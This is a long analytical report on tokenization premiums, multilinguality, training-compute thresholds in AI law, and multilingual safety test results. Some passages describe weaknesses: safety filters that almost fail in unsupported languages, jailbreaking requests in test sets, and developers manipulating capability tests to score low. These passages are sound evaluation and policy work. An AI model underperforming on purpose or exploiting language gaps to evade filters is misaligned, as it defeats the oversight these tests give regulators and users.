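This would be right if a model read its whole training corpus as one sequence and did nothing but attention. In practice, developers cut the corpus into sequences of a fixed length. By Kaplan and colleagues' formulas, a forward pass takes 2N + 2Lsd operations per token, where L is the number of layers, s the sequence length and d the width. A standard transformer has N = 12Ld² parameters, so attention adds

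2Lsd / 2N = s / (12d)

to the main term. The backward pass triples both parts, so training takes 6N × (1 + s/(12d)) operations per token. Llama 3.1 405B has a width of 16,384, and Meta trained it mostly on sequences of 8,192 tokens, so attention adds 1/24, or about 4%.

If the sequence length stays the same, a corpus with twice as many tokens fills twice as many sequences, and the training compute doubles. A developer might instead double the sequence length so that each sequence still holds the same content. The attention part then rises to 2/24, and the total compute grows by a factor of 2 × (26/24) / (25/24) = 2.08.

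| Tokens relative to English | Same sequence length | Sequences lengthened to hold the same content | Estimate in *The Token Tax* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $105 million | $105 million | $105 million |
| 2 | $210 million | $218 million | $420 million |
| 5 | $525 million | $609 million | $2.6 billion |

Attention would make the compute nearly quadruple only if the sequences were much longer than 12d, about 197,000 tokens for this model.

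Limisiewicz and colleagues found that the best ratio of training data to parameters stays nearly constant in bytes, not tokens, at around 60 bytes per parameter for English. Splitting the same text into more tokens is therefore no reason to build a larger model. A developer who instead followed the common rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter would respond to twice as many tokens by doubling the model's size too. Since C = 6ND, compute would quadruple, which is another way to arrive at the factor of four.

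### The curse of multilinguality

Most models are trained on many languages at once. When a model's size is fixed, adding languages at first improves performance in those with little training text, because the model applies what it learned from other languages. Beyond some number of languages, performance in each one gets worse. Researchers call this the curse of multilinguality, a term that *Cross-Lingual Sentiment Misalignment* (2026) traces to Conneau and colleagues (2020). *Speculative Decoding and the Curse of Multilinguality* (2026) gives the usual explanation, which is that languages share many of a model's parameters but each also needs some of its own, so adding more eventually exhausts the model's capacity. The decline is largest in small models and may be slight in very large ones.

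Languages in a shared model also compete for vocabulary entries, which could in principle explain the curse of multilinguality. *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (2026) tested models that read images of text and have no tokenizer. As the number of languages grew, scores in the original four fell on all five benchmarks, even though the training data for those four stayed the same. Competition for vocabulary is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. Adding languages in a script the model had already been trained on lowered scores about as much as adding new scripts. A larger model recovered all the losses.

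*ÜberWeb* (2026), which reports experiments in 13 languages, attributes many of the losses reported in multilingual training to poor data rather than a lack of model capacity. Better English text improved scores in 12 of the other languages by 3.9% on average, and better text in those languages improved English scores by 1.2%. But on the narrow task of converting informal spelling to standard spelling, *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026) reports that a fixed-size model got worse beyond two or three languages. Letting the training data grow with the number of languages reduced the decline but did not prevent it. Capacity seems to limit small models, and poor data makes the problem worse.

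There may be no hard limit in principle on how many languages a model can handle. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that the space in which a model represents meanings needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of languages. The proof doesn't cover the rest of the model, or whether training would produce a space structured this way.

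Limisiewicz and colleagues also trained models on all six of their languages together, with the amount of text in each language proportional to its byte premium. English made up about a tenth of the bytes. At 10²⁰ FLOP, the joint models reached 1.101 bits per byte in English, almost exactly what the English-only models reached with a tenth of the compute. So in this case, sharing a model had little effect on English beyond reducing its share of the training to about a tenth.

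### How much compute additional languages take

Longpre and colleagues put the curse into a formula. They trained models on mixtures of 4 to 50 languages, with equal numbers of tokens per language, and fitted

loss = L∞ + A × K^φ / N^α + B × K^ψ / D^β,

where K is the number of languages, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens per language. L∞ is the loss that no amount of training removes. They found φ = 0.11, so each added language makes a given number of parameters count for less. They also found ψ = −0.04, so each language needs slightly less text of its own when others are present.

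To keep the loss constant, N and D have to change so that neither fraction grows. Longpre and colleagues calculate that four times as many languages require 1.4 times the parameters and 2.74 times the total tokens, or 32% fewer tokens per language. Multiplying the two increases gives 3.84 times the compute, which matches their rule that compute grows as the number of languages to the power of 0.97. By the same rule, twice as many languages require 1.18 times the parameters, 1.66 times the tokens and 1.96 times the compute.

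Training a second, separate model for the new languages would take 2 times the compute. Sharing one model saves only about 2%, because the extra parameters use up nearly everything gained from needing less text. (The formula also counts tokens, not content, so languages with high premiums get less content than English.)

*Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (Dag, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding languages does less harm to performance in a different design, the mixture-of-experts model. Such a model contains several alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and uses only some of them for each token, so more experts add capacity with little additional compute. The researchers trained models with 1, 4, 16 or 32 experts on up to 200 languages. When they increased the number of languages from 12 to 200 and kept the number of tokens per original language the same,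 the loss in the original 12 rose by 0.080 in models with one expert and by 0.014 in models with 32, an 83% smaller rise. In repeat runs at one model size, the rise was between 66% and 84% smaller.

The table compares the compute needed in the two studies. Dag and colleagues went from 50 to 200 languages, which is two doublings, and their figures for a single doubling are based on the assumption that each one multiplies compute by the same factor.

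| What stays constant | Twice the languages | Four times the languages |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, by the formula in *ATLAS* | 1.96 | 3.84 |
| Average loss of the original languages, 32 experts | 1.39 | 1.92 |
| Loss of every original language, 32 experts | 1.52 | 2.32 |

The experts account for only part of the difference. Longpre and colleagues gave every language the same number of tokens, so each new language took as much training as an original one. Dag and colleagues gave more tokens to languages with more text, and the 150 languages they added had less text than the original 50. Keeping the number of tokens per original language constant therefore took 1.75 times the compute, rather than the 4 times it would have taken with equal shares. Restoring the average loss took about 10% more compute than that, and restoring the loss for every language took about 33% more. Their largest models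 had only 590 million active parameters in the main experiments, so these factors may be different for commercial models.

At 1.92 times the compute, the average loss was back to its old level, but 32 of the original 50 languages did worse than before.

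## Training-compute thresholds: what the laws count and how language changes the total

A developer who wants a model to work in more languages usually has to train it on more tokens (D), and often with more parameters (N). Both increase the training compute, C = 6ND, and several laws place duties on developers whose total exceeds a fixed threshold.

### The rules in December 2026

The most detailed rules are in the European Union's AI Act. Under Article 51(2), a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train "shall be presumed to have high impact capabilities", and so counts as a model with systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A developer can try to show the Commission that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk.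 Heim and Koessler point out that Recital 111 suggests counting the compute used for fine-tuning and generating synthetic data as well as for pretraining.

The Commission can classify a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as posing systemic risk, using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. These include the number of parameters, the number of users and the size of the training data, for example "measured through tokens".

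The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 add two lower thresholds. A model usually counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate either language or text-prompted images or video. The developer of such a model has to provide documentation and have a copyright policy. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute.

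In the United States, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure and takes effect in January 2027. Much of the academic debate also concerns a 2023 executive order that set a 10²⁶ threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

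The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 but did not change the 10²⁵ figure. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amends nothing between Articles 50 and 56, so Article 51, which sets the figure, is unchanged. An unofficial guide of the same title lists eleven changes, none of them to Annex XIII. The Commission can change the figure through a delegated act, without a new law. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

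None of these thresholds depends on the language of the training text. An operation counts the same whether the model uses it to process a whole English word or one byte of a Malayalam letter.

### The same text in more tokens

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of English text takes 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 37% below the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. If the same content were in languages that need 1.59 times as many tokens as English on average, the corpus would be 23.9 trillion tokens and the training compute would reach the threshold.

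Many widely used languages have premiums of about this size. French had a premium of 1.58 with Llama 3's tokenizer in Serval's count, and Hindi has one of 1.57 with GPT-4o's, so training on a corpus entirely in either language would fall just short of the threshold. If attention adds 8% to the compute, the premium needed falls to 1.47, and both languages would exceed it.

Models of this size usually learn from a mixture of languages, in which English often has the largest share. The average premium then depends on how much of the content each language makes up:

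average premium = sum over all languages of (share of content × premium).

The table applies this to the 70-billion-parameter model. The third column assumes the developer trains on all of the text, and the last column assumes the developer stops at 15 trillion tokens.

| Mix by content | Average premium | Compute for the same text | Content covered by 15 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| All English | 1.00 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 100% |
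| 1% at a premium of 10 | 1.09 | 6.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 92% |
| 10% at a premium of 2 | 1.10 | 6.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 91% |
| 40% at a premium of 1.5 | 1.20 | 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 83% |
| 30% at a premium of 3 | 1.60 | 1.01 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 63% |

A language with a premium of 10 that makes up 1% of the content raises the total by only 9%. It would have to make up 6.5% to bring the model to the threshold. Languages with such high premiums rarely have that much text. Even Hindi and Swahili each had less than 0.3% as many tokens as English in the web corpus that Longpre and colleagues used.

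But developers often repeat scarce text, and each repetition counts toward the total. If they train the model on the same 1% four times, the total rises by 39% instead of 9%.

The effect of a premium also depends on whether a language's percentage refers to content or to tokens. In the second row of the table, the language with a premium of 10 makes up 1% of the content but 9% of the tokens. If it made up 1% of the tokens, it would be about 0.1% of the content, and the average premium would be 1.01. Developers usually describe their training data in tokens, so applying a premium directly to a published percentage overstates the effect.

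Apertus, a public Swiss model released in 2025, happens to match the example. According to its developers, the larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages, with about 40% of the data not in English. By C = 6ND, this comes to 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the 40% refers to tokens and the average premium of the other languages is 2, the same content in English would take 12 trillion tokens and 5.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Language would then have added 25% to the total, or 15% if the average premium is 1.5. Apertus is below the EU threshold with or without this addition.

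Synthetic data can also add to the total for languages with little text. Suppose a developer uses a 70-billion-parameter model to translate English text into such a language. Generating a trillion tokens at 2N operations per token takes 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, and training a model of the same size on them takes another 4.2 × 10²³. Together these are about 9% of the total in the example, and both grow in proportion to the premium. Recital 111 explicitly mentions synthetic data generation. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends leaving out the compute used to generate data that could be reused to train other models. Under that rule, most translated text would count only when a model trains on it.

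### The same number of tokens

Training the model on a fixed budget of 15 trillion tokens takes 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP regardless of the languages used, so a high tokenization premium can't raise the total above a threshold.

Developers of models near 10²⁵ FLOP are often in this position for languages with plenty of text, and low-resource languages make up little of the total. The tokenization premium is therefore unlikely to change whether a large general model crosses the threshold.

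The premium affects smaller models made for one language more, because they have no English text to lower the average. Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion English tokens takes 8.4 × 10²² FLOP, just below the threshold for general-purpose models. Training it on the same content in French would cross it, at 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, even with Mistral's tokenizer, which had the lowest French premium in Serval's count, at 1.31. The duties at this level are fairly light, though.

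The one-third rule for modified models matters to developers who adapt an existing model to their language. If the number of parameters stays the same, a third of the compute means a third of the tokens. A developer could therefore train the 70-billion-parameter model on another 5 trillion tokens before becoming the provider of a new model. In a language with a premium of 3, those tokens hold as much content as about 1.7 trillion English tokens, and hardly any language with such a premium has that much text.

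The rule can apply sooner when the original model's training compute is unknown and can't be estimated, because the guidelines then set the threshold at a third of 10²³ FLOP for an ordinary general-purpose model. A model with 8 billion parameters reaches that threshold after about 690 billion tokens. In a language with a token premium of 3, those tokens carry as much content as 230 billion tokens of English.

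The token criterion in Annex XIII has a different weakness, which is that a corpus's token count changes when a developer switches tokenizers, as Anthropic did in 2026, even if the data stays the same. Training compute also depends on the tokenizer, but a higher compute total at least means that the developer performed more operations. This weakness has limited effect because Annex XIII mentions tokens only as an example and sets no token threshold.

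### Hooker's case: more languages, more compute

The best-known objection to thresholds on behalf of multilingual models concerns how much compute different kinds of models need, rather than token counts. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) argues that these needs vary so much that a single threshold favours some kinds of models over others. Code models and biological models typically need less compute than general language models. Multilingual models tend to need more for each language they cover, because of the curse of multilinguality. A threshold therefore "may penalize multilingual models" that give more people access to the technology.

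Hooker headed the research lab at Cohere, which develops multilingual models, and so had a stake in the question. The essay also doesn't estimate how much compute an additional language takes. Later experiments support the basic point, but their estimates of the extra compute differ. Doubling the number of languages takes 1.96 times as much compute according to Longpre and colleagues' formula, and 1.39 times as much in Dag and colleagues' models with 32 experts.

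Suppose the 70-billion-parameter model covers 50 languages. If performance stayed the same, it would reach 10²⁵ FLOP at about 80 languages by the formula and at about 130 by Dag and colleagues' figure. These are rough extrapolations from much smaller models, and the two studies divided the text between languages differently. But the estimates suggest that covering more languages can add considerably more compute than the extra tokens from a few high-premium languages. The two effects multiply, so a developer who doubles the number of languages and raises the average premium by 10% would need 1.5 to 2.2 times the compute to keep the content and performance in each language the same.

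Whether this amounts to a penalty depends on which risk the threshold targets. If the concern is the most dangerous thing a model can do in any language, adding languages raises compute without raising the risk much, and Hooker is right that the threshold overstates the danger. But if risk also depends on how many people use a model, adding languages can increase the risk. Heim and Koessler consider the number of users a good indicator of risk from accidents and, to some extent, from misuse, and Annex XIII includes it.

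### Compared with other sources of error

The threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP in the EU and ten times higher, 10²⁶, in California and New York. The table compares the effects of language with this tenfold gap and with algorithmic progress, which reduces the compute needed to reach a given performance. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), whose work Heim and Koessler cite, estimated that this compute halves about every eight months. The third column gives each factor as a share of the tenfold gap on a logarithmic scale.

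| Change | Factor | Share of the tenfold step | Equivalent algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the content at a premium of 10 | 1.09 | 4% | 1 month |
| Twice the languages, 32 experts | 1.39 | 14% | 4 months |
| Two ways of measuring the same compute | 1.4 | 15% | 4 months |
| All content at a premium of 1.59 | 1.59 | 20% | 5 months |
| Twice the languages, by the formula in *ATLAS* | 1.96 | 29% | 8 months |
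| From 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP | 10 | 100% | 27 months |

Erben and colleagues measured the error by comparing two common estimates of training compute for 23 models. One multiplies parameters by tokens, as C = 6ND does, and the other multiplies the chips' speed by their running time and the share of their capacity in use. The estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They therefore recommend using the geometric mean of the two, and would let developers leave out minor steps that add up to less than 20% of the total. A premium that raises compute by 9% is well below both the average gap between the estimates and the 20% allowance.

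A threshold is still a sharp cutoff, so even a small factor matters to a developer just below it. If the training compute of models were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP, a 9% increase would move about one model in 27 over the 10²⁵ threshold. A 59% increase would move one in five.

Algorithmic progress has probably changed the meaning of the EU threshold far more than language has. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, 28 months before December 2026. If compute requirements kept halving every eight months, 10²⁵ FLOP now achieves what would have taken about 11 × 10²⁵ FLOP then. The eight-month estimate has a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months and is based on models from before 2024. Even if the halving time were 14 months, the factor would be 4, more than any realistic mix of languages adds through token premiums.

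### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler answer Hooker directly, though they don't discuss languages. They agree that compute is a crude measure of risk. It correlates with a model's loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk, but none of these links is perfect. They defend it because it is easy to calculate, developers know it approximately before training begins, and outsiders such as cloud providers can check it without seeing the model. They conclude that regulators should use compute as a first filter to pick out models for closer scrutiny, and that evaluations of what a model can do should then determine which safety measures it needs.

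Wrongly classifying a multilingual model as above the compute threshold has limited consequences. Its developer has to notify the Commission and evaluate the model, but can still release it. The EU procedure for contesting the classification also seems well suited to this case. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and a model that crossed the threshold because it covers many languages will usually be well behind them.

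The reply is weaker on costs. Heim and Koessler expect a threshold to spare small organisations, because only well-funded ones can afford so much compute. But they estimated in 2024 that renting the chips for 10²⁵ FLOP costs only about $7 million, excluding staff and earlier experiments. A university consortium or a government could spend that on a model for its region's languages and then have to pay for risk assessments designed for the largest companies. Contesting the classification also takes work and may fail.

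Erben and colleagues, who include Heim, recommend raising the EU threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP for a different reason. They think the current threshold covers too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and would rather have regulators focus on the 10 to 20 most advanced. Their study doesn't represent the Commission's position. The change would also solve most of the language problem. The model with 70 billion parameters would reach the new threshold only with an average premium of 15.9, which is higher than Petrov and colleagues measured for any language with GPT-4's tokenizer.

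### Capable models below the line

A threshold can also miss models that it should cover. In *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy paper based on Hooker's essay, Cohere (2024) warns that a growing number of models below a threshold may be more capable than models above it but face less scrutiny. In one of Hooker's examples, Cohere's multilingual model Aya 23 easily outperforms the older BLOOM, though Aya 23 has 8 billion parameters and BLOOM has 176 billion.

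A better tokenizer can by itself bring a model under a threshold. Suppose a developer plans an English model that would take 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. In one comparison, SuperBPE tokens held 15.5% more characters than ordinary BPE tokens, so the same text would take 13% fewer tokens. With the same number of parameters and the same training text, the total would fall to about 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

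In other languages the reduction can be much larger. Training a model on Hindi text with GPT-4's tokenizer might take 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. GPT-4o's tokenizer would split the same text into about a third as many tokens, reducing the compute to roughly 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The second model would probably perform no worse, since GPT-4o's Hindi tokens are close to the best size that Limisiewicz and colleagues found.

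Heim and Koessler would call this progress rather than evasion, since developers have good reasons to use efficient tokenizers anyway. The savings are also limited because a premium can't fall much below 1, while algorithmic progress as a whole has no obvious limit.

Thresholds give developers a reason to save compute, as Erben and colleagues point out. Using a more efficient tokenizer is a fairly harmless way to do it, and fewer tokens per text also mean lower prices for users. Dropping languages would be worse. A language with a premium of 10 that makes up 1% of the content accounts for 9% of the compute, so a developer planning to use 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP could get below 10²⁵ by leaving that language out. There is no public evidence that any developer has done this, but dropping the languages with the highest premiums would save the most compute for the content lost.

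Regulators have some ways to catch capable models that fall below the compute threshold. The Commission can use the criteria in Annex XIII to classify such a model as having systemic risk. Erben and colleagues also suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. This is meant to catch developers who underreport, but it would also draw attention to models that are more efficient.

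### Possible remedies

Counting bytes instead of tokens would make the size of a corpus independent of the tokenizer, but it wouldn't treat languages equally. Amharic's premium would fall from 6.76 in tokens, with GPT-4o's tokenizer, to 1.72 in bytes, while Hindi's would rise from 1.57 to 2.37. Bytes also don't measure the size of the model, so they couldn't replace compute. A regulator could combine bytes with compute by converting bytes into a standard number of tokens, but languages written in three-byte scripts would still be at a disadvantage.

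Another option is to count content, by dividing the tokens in each language by that language's premium:

adjusted compute = 6N × sum over all languages of (tokens / premium).

For Apertus, with an average premium of 2 for languages other than English, the adjusted total is 5.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP instead of 6.3 × 10²⁴. The adjustment looks fair, but it depends on premiums that vary with the kind of text and are uncertain for many languages. Regulators would also have to decide how to treat program code and pages that mix several languages.

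More basically, the adjustment ignores computation that may have improved the model. Limisiewicz and colleagues' single-byte models needed 2.3 to 2.7 times the compute of the four-byte models to perform equally well. Dividing their compute by four would understate it by a factor of 1.5 to 1.7 relative to those four-byte models. Dividing the two-byte models' compute by two would understate it by an even larger factor. For moderate premiums, unadjusted compute is probably the better guide to capability.

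Separate thresholds for multilingual models would address Hooker's objection most directly, but Hooker explains why they would be hard to run. The 2023 executive order set a lower threshold, 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A developer could avoid it by keeping such data just under half of the total. If multilingual models had a higher threshold, a developer could add enough Spanish or French text to qualify for it. Governments would also have to set and update each threshold.

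Hooker instead proposes a relative threshold that would cover, for example, the top 5% to 10% of each year's models, ranked on an index of several measures and compared with similar models. A multilingual model would then no longer be compared with English ones on compute alone. But developers couldn't be sure before training whether a model would be covered, because that would depend on what others release that year. Erben and colleagues suggest a simpler relative threshold, for example a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run, with a review twice a year.

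Capability tests come closest to measuring what the laws are concerned with, and their results don't depend on how many tokens a text takes. But Heim and Koessler note that the tests are expensive and possible only once training is under way, and that a developer who wants a low score can manipulate them. Models can also score far lower in one language than in another, so a test meant to find the most a model can do should use the languages the model handles best. For a model trained mainly on Chinese or Hindi, testing only in English could miss some of its abilities.

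Some researchers favour "effective compute", which also counts gains from better algorithms. It expresses a model's performance as the compute an older method would have needed to match it. Heim and Koessler find the idea promising but advise regulators against using it for now, partly because there is no agreed measure of performance. If regulators chose loss as the measure, they would have to calculate it in total bits on a parallel text to compare models across languages.

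The simplest improvement to the current rules would be to collect better information, which wouldn't require changing the threshold. Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report the length of the training run, the chips they use and the basic design of the model when they notify the Commission. Developers could add the number of tokens and bytes in each language with little extra work, because they have to choose the language mix before training. If a developer contests a classification, the Commission could then see how much of the compute total comes from token premiums.

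## Safety training and safety test results by language

By spring 2025, few developers had said much about safety training in languages other than English. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the reports on 24 leading models. Twenty of the models were widely multilingual, but only five of the reports described multilingual safety training and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful answers. Meta's red-teaming results for Llama 3 cover eight languages.

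### Claude's tests in seven languages

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a model released in September 2026, lists the languages of its safety tests as Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. In describing the model's training, Anthropic doesn't list the languages of its safety training and notes only that Claude is multilingual and that its output quality varies by language.

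The tests cover 16 policy areas and include both harmful requests and harmless requests on sensitive subjects. For harmful requests, Anthropic measures the harmless response rate, the share of answers that didn't help with the harm. This counts safe answers as well as refusals. For harmless requests, it measures how often the model wrongly declines. The API columns show results for the model without added instructions, and the Claude.ai columns show results for the consumer product, where the model also gets Anthropic's standing instructions.

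| Model | Harmless responses, API | Harmless responses, Claude.ai | Wrongful refusals, API | Wrongful refusals, Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

These are averages over all seven languages, so one language could score much lower than the rest. If every language had the same number of requests, Fable 5.1's 94.67% on the API could mean about 95% in each, or 100% in six languages and 63% in the seventh. Its higher average on Claude.ai would mean that no language was below 96.7%. The 0% for wrongful refusals on the API means the model answered the harmless requests in all seven languages.

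Fable 5.1's results are unlikely to be uneven across languages if it resembles an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Section 8*, an unofficial summary of that model's system card, its results differed only minimally across the same seven languages. The average harmless response rate was 97.84%, and the model wrongly refused 0.06% of harmless requests.

All seven languages have many millions of speakers, and their known premiums are far below the highest. Hindi, for example, has a much lower premium with GPT-4o's tokenizer than Odia or Amharic. The tests therefore provide no direct evidence about the languages with the highest premiums. Since Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic has also compared the accuracy of answers in English and several low-resource languages, but this doesn't measure which requests a model declines.

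### Filter models

Many services also use a separate filter model, which checks requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) and *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) describe several filters that researchers have released. Much of the training data for these filters comes from English text, even when a filter supports many languages.

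| Filter | Languages | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | English | English |
| CultureGuard | 9 | 386,000 examples, adapted from English and machine-translated |
| SEALGuard | 9 used in Southeast Asia | 266,000 requests, some local and some translated |
| PolyGuard | 17 | 1.91 million examples, 77% of them machine-translated from English |
| DuoGuard | 29, of which its developers tested 4 | Original data 81% English, the rest French, Spanish and German |

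Safety filters can fail almost completely in a language they weren't made for. RabakBench, a test set from Singapore, scores filters by F1, which combines the share of harmful messages a filter catches with the share of the messages it flags that are harmful. WildGuard scored 78.89% on Singlish, Singapore's English-based creole, but 2.32% on Tamil. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails scored 66.50% on Singlish and 0.06% on Chinese.

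The Chinese result is probably due to Amazon not having prepared the filter for Chinese. High token counts can't explain it, because Chinese has a low token premium with most tokenizers. People in Singapore use all these languages on the same platforms, so a message that the filter blocks in Singlish could get through in Chinese.

### Which languages researchers study

Safety research also concentrates on English. Yong and colleagues reviewed nearly 300 papers from 2020 to 2024 and found about ten times as many on English as on Chinese, and the gap was growing. They only included papers that had "safe" or "safety" in the abstract and came from conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics. The review therefore misses some work on other languages, including MultiJail, a widely used multilingual test set presented at a machine-learning conference.

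Lemofouet and colleagues focused on low-resource languages in their August 2026 systematic review. They started with about 1,500 papers and kept 50, using a Claude model for part of the screening. Most of the test sets they found are translated, and they name only three for African languages. They included only studies written in English, so they may have missed local work.

Tests in 2023 found that GPT-4 refused harmful requests far less often in low-resource languages than in widely used ones. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a different kind of failure, in which OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b generated false assurances in Hausa, a West African language, that toxic local products were safe for people. A translated list of harmful requests would probably not reveal this, because the question sounds innocent and recognizing the danger requires knowing the product.

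Researchers have put more effort into testing models' abilities in low-resource languages than their safety. In Mustafa and Wu's review of 37 test sets, nine of the ten on general abilities focus on low-resource languages, compared with only seven of the 27 on safety. *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (2026), another systematic review, also identifies dataset availability as a challenge.

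Even safety tests that cover many languages mostly use standard written language. Of the 27 safety sets, 18 do not cover dialects or sentences that mix languages. On IndoSafety, a test set for Indonesia, models that seemed safe in formal Indonesian gave unsafe answers much more often in colloquial Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau.

### The government institutes' exercises

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise by institutes and government offices from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. They tested two open-weight models from 2024, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, with human graders in each language. The languages were English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu.

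The English set had 699 requests. Of these, 251 were jailbreaking attempts, which try to get a model to ignore its instructions or safety rules, and 148 concerned privacy. Intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime had 100 requests each. The institutes used human and machine translation to produce more than 6,000 requests in other languages, and native speakers checked them. Some languages had only part of the set. Cantonese, for example, had no jailbreaking requests.

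A third language model, and then human annotators, graded every answer as acceptable only if it was both safe and relevant. Where the two grades differed, the human grade counted. The institutes published the results without saying which results belonged to which model.

On average, 85.1% of Model A's answers and 73.7% of Model B's were acceptable. Results in other languages were generally somewhat lower than in English, but within about 10 to 15 percentage points. The languages with lower results included Mandarin and Japanese, not just languages with little text online.

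Jailbreaking was generally the weakest category in the languages whose tests included it. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models gave acceptable answers to only about half of the jailbreaking requests. In Kiswahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points in some categories. A weak result in a language can therefore depend largely on how a developer built and trained the model.

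Both models did worse on privacy in English than in some other languages. The gap between English and the best language was about 8 points for Model A and 14 for Model B. With 148 requests per language, chance could easily produce Model A's gap, especially since this compares English with the best of several languages. Chance is less likely to explain Model B's gap.

The institutes ran the test once per language, after checking that repeated runs in English and Japanese gave consistent results. Both models are also more than two years old, so the exercise is more useful for learning how to test than for judging how current models behave.

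A later exercise, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), tested AI agents in English and eight other languages on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. Two models graded the results instead of one, again with human checks. The institutes also translated the agents' standing instructions and the grading instructions into the language of each task, to see how this affected the output and the grading.

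### Four West African languages

The gaps are much larger in LSR, a benchmark for Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Igala. Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in January 2026 with 14 harmful requests per language. The last two columns of the table show the share of English refusals that the model no longer made in the other language. Faruna defines this as

loss = 1 − (refusal rate in the language / refusal rate in English).

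| Language | Refusal rate | Loss as published | Loss by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | about 90% | 0 | 0 |
| Yoruba | about 55% | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Igbo | about 50% | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Hausa | about 40% | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Igala | about 35% | 0.55 | 0.61 |

The published figures are the English refusal rate minus the other language's rate. This differs from the formula and slightly understates the loss as Faruna defines it.

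With only 14 requests, each one changes the refusal rate by 7 percentage points. The model refused about 13 requests in English and five in Igala, a difference that chance would rarely produce. But Yoruba and Igala differ by only about three requests. Faruna notes that the four languages rank in the same order by refusal rate as by the amount of text they have online, but the sample is too small to establish the refusal ranking.

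Some of the gap could also come from the wording of the requests rather than their language. The English requests were direct, while Faruna wrote the others natively and put them in a cultural context. Faruna says such a context made the model comply more often in English too, but the paper gives no refusal rate for English requests worded that way.

The grading probably widens the gap further. A program looked for English phrases such as "I cannot" and "apologize", so it would normally count a refusal written in Yoruba as compliance. It also counted answers under 20 words as likely refusals, which can misclassify short compliant answers. Grading doesn't account for the whole gap, because Faruna documents one case of real compliance in each of the four languages. But the refusal rates are too uncertain to compare with those from other tests.

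Models also did worse on two larger safety test sets in languages with less text. On S-Eval, safety scores were 55.85% in Chinese and 46.15% in Swahili, according to Mustafa and Wu. On MultiJail, which has 315 English requests and their translations into nine other languages, models gave harmful answers about three times as often in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones.

### Refusing harmless requests

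A model that refused everything in Bengali would get a perfect score on harmful requests and be useless to Bengali speakers. Tests of safety therefore need harmless requests as well, but many leave them out. Mustafa and Wu found that only five of the 27 safety test sets systematically measure wrongful refusals or false alarms, while seven ignore them. (These counts are approximate. When a second rater scored a third of the 37 test sets on the same scale, the two agreed exactly in 51% of cases.)

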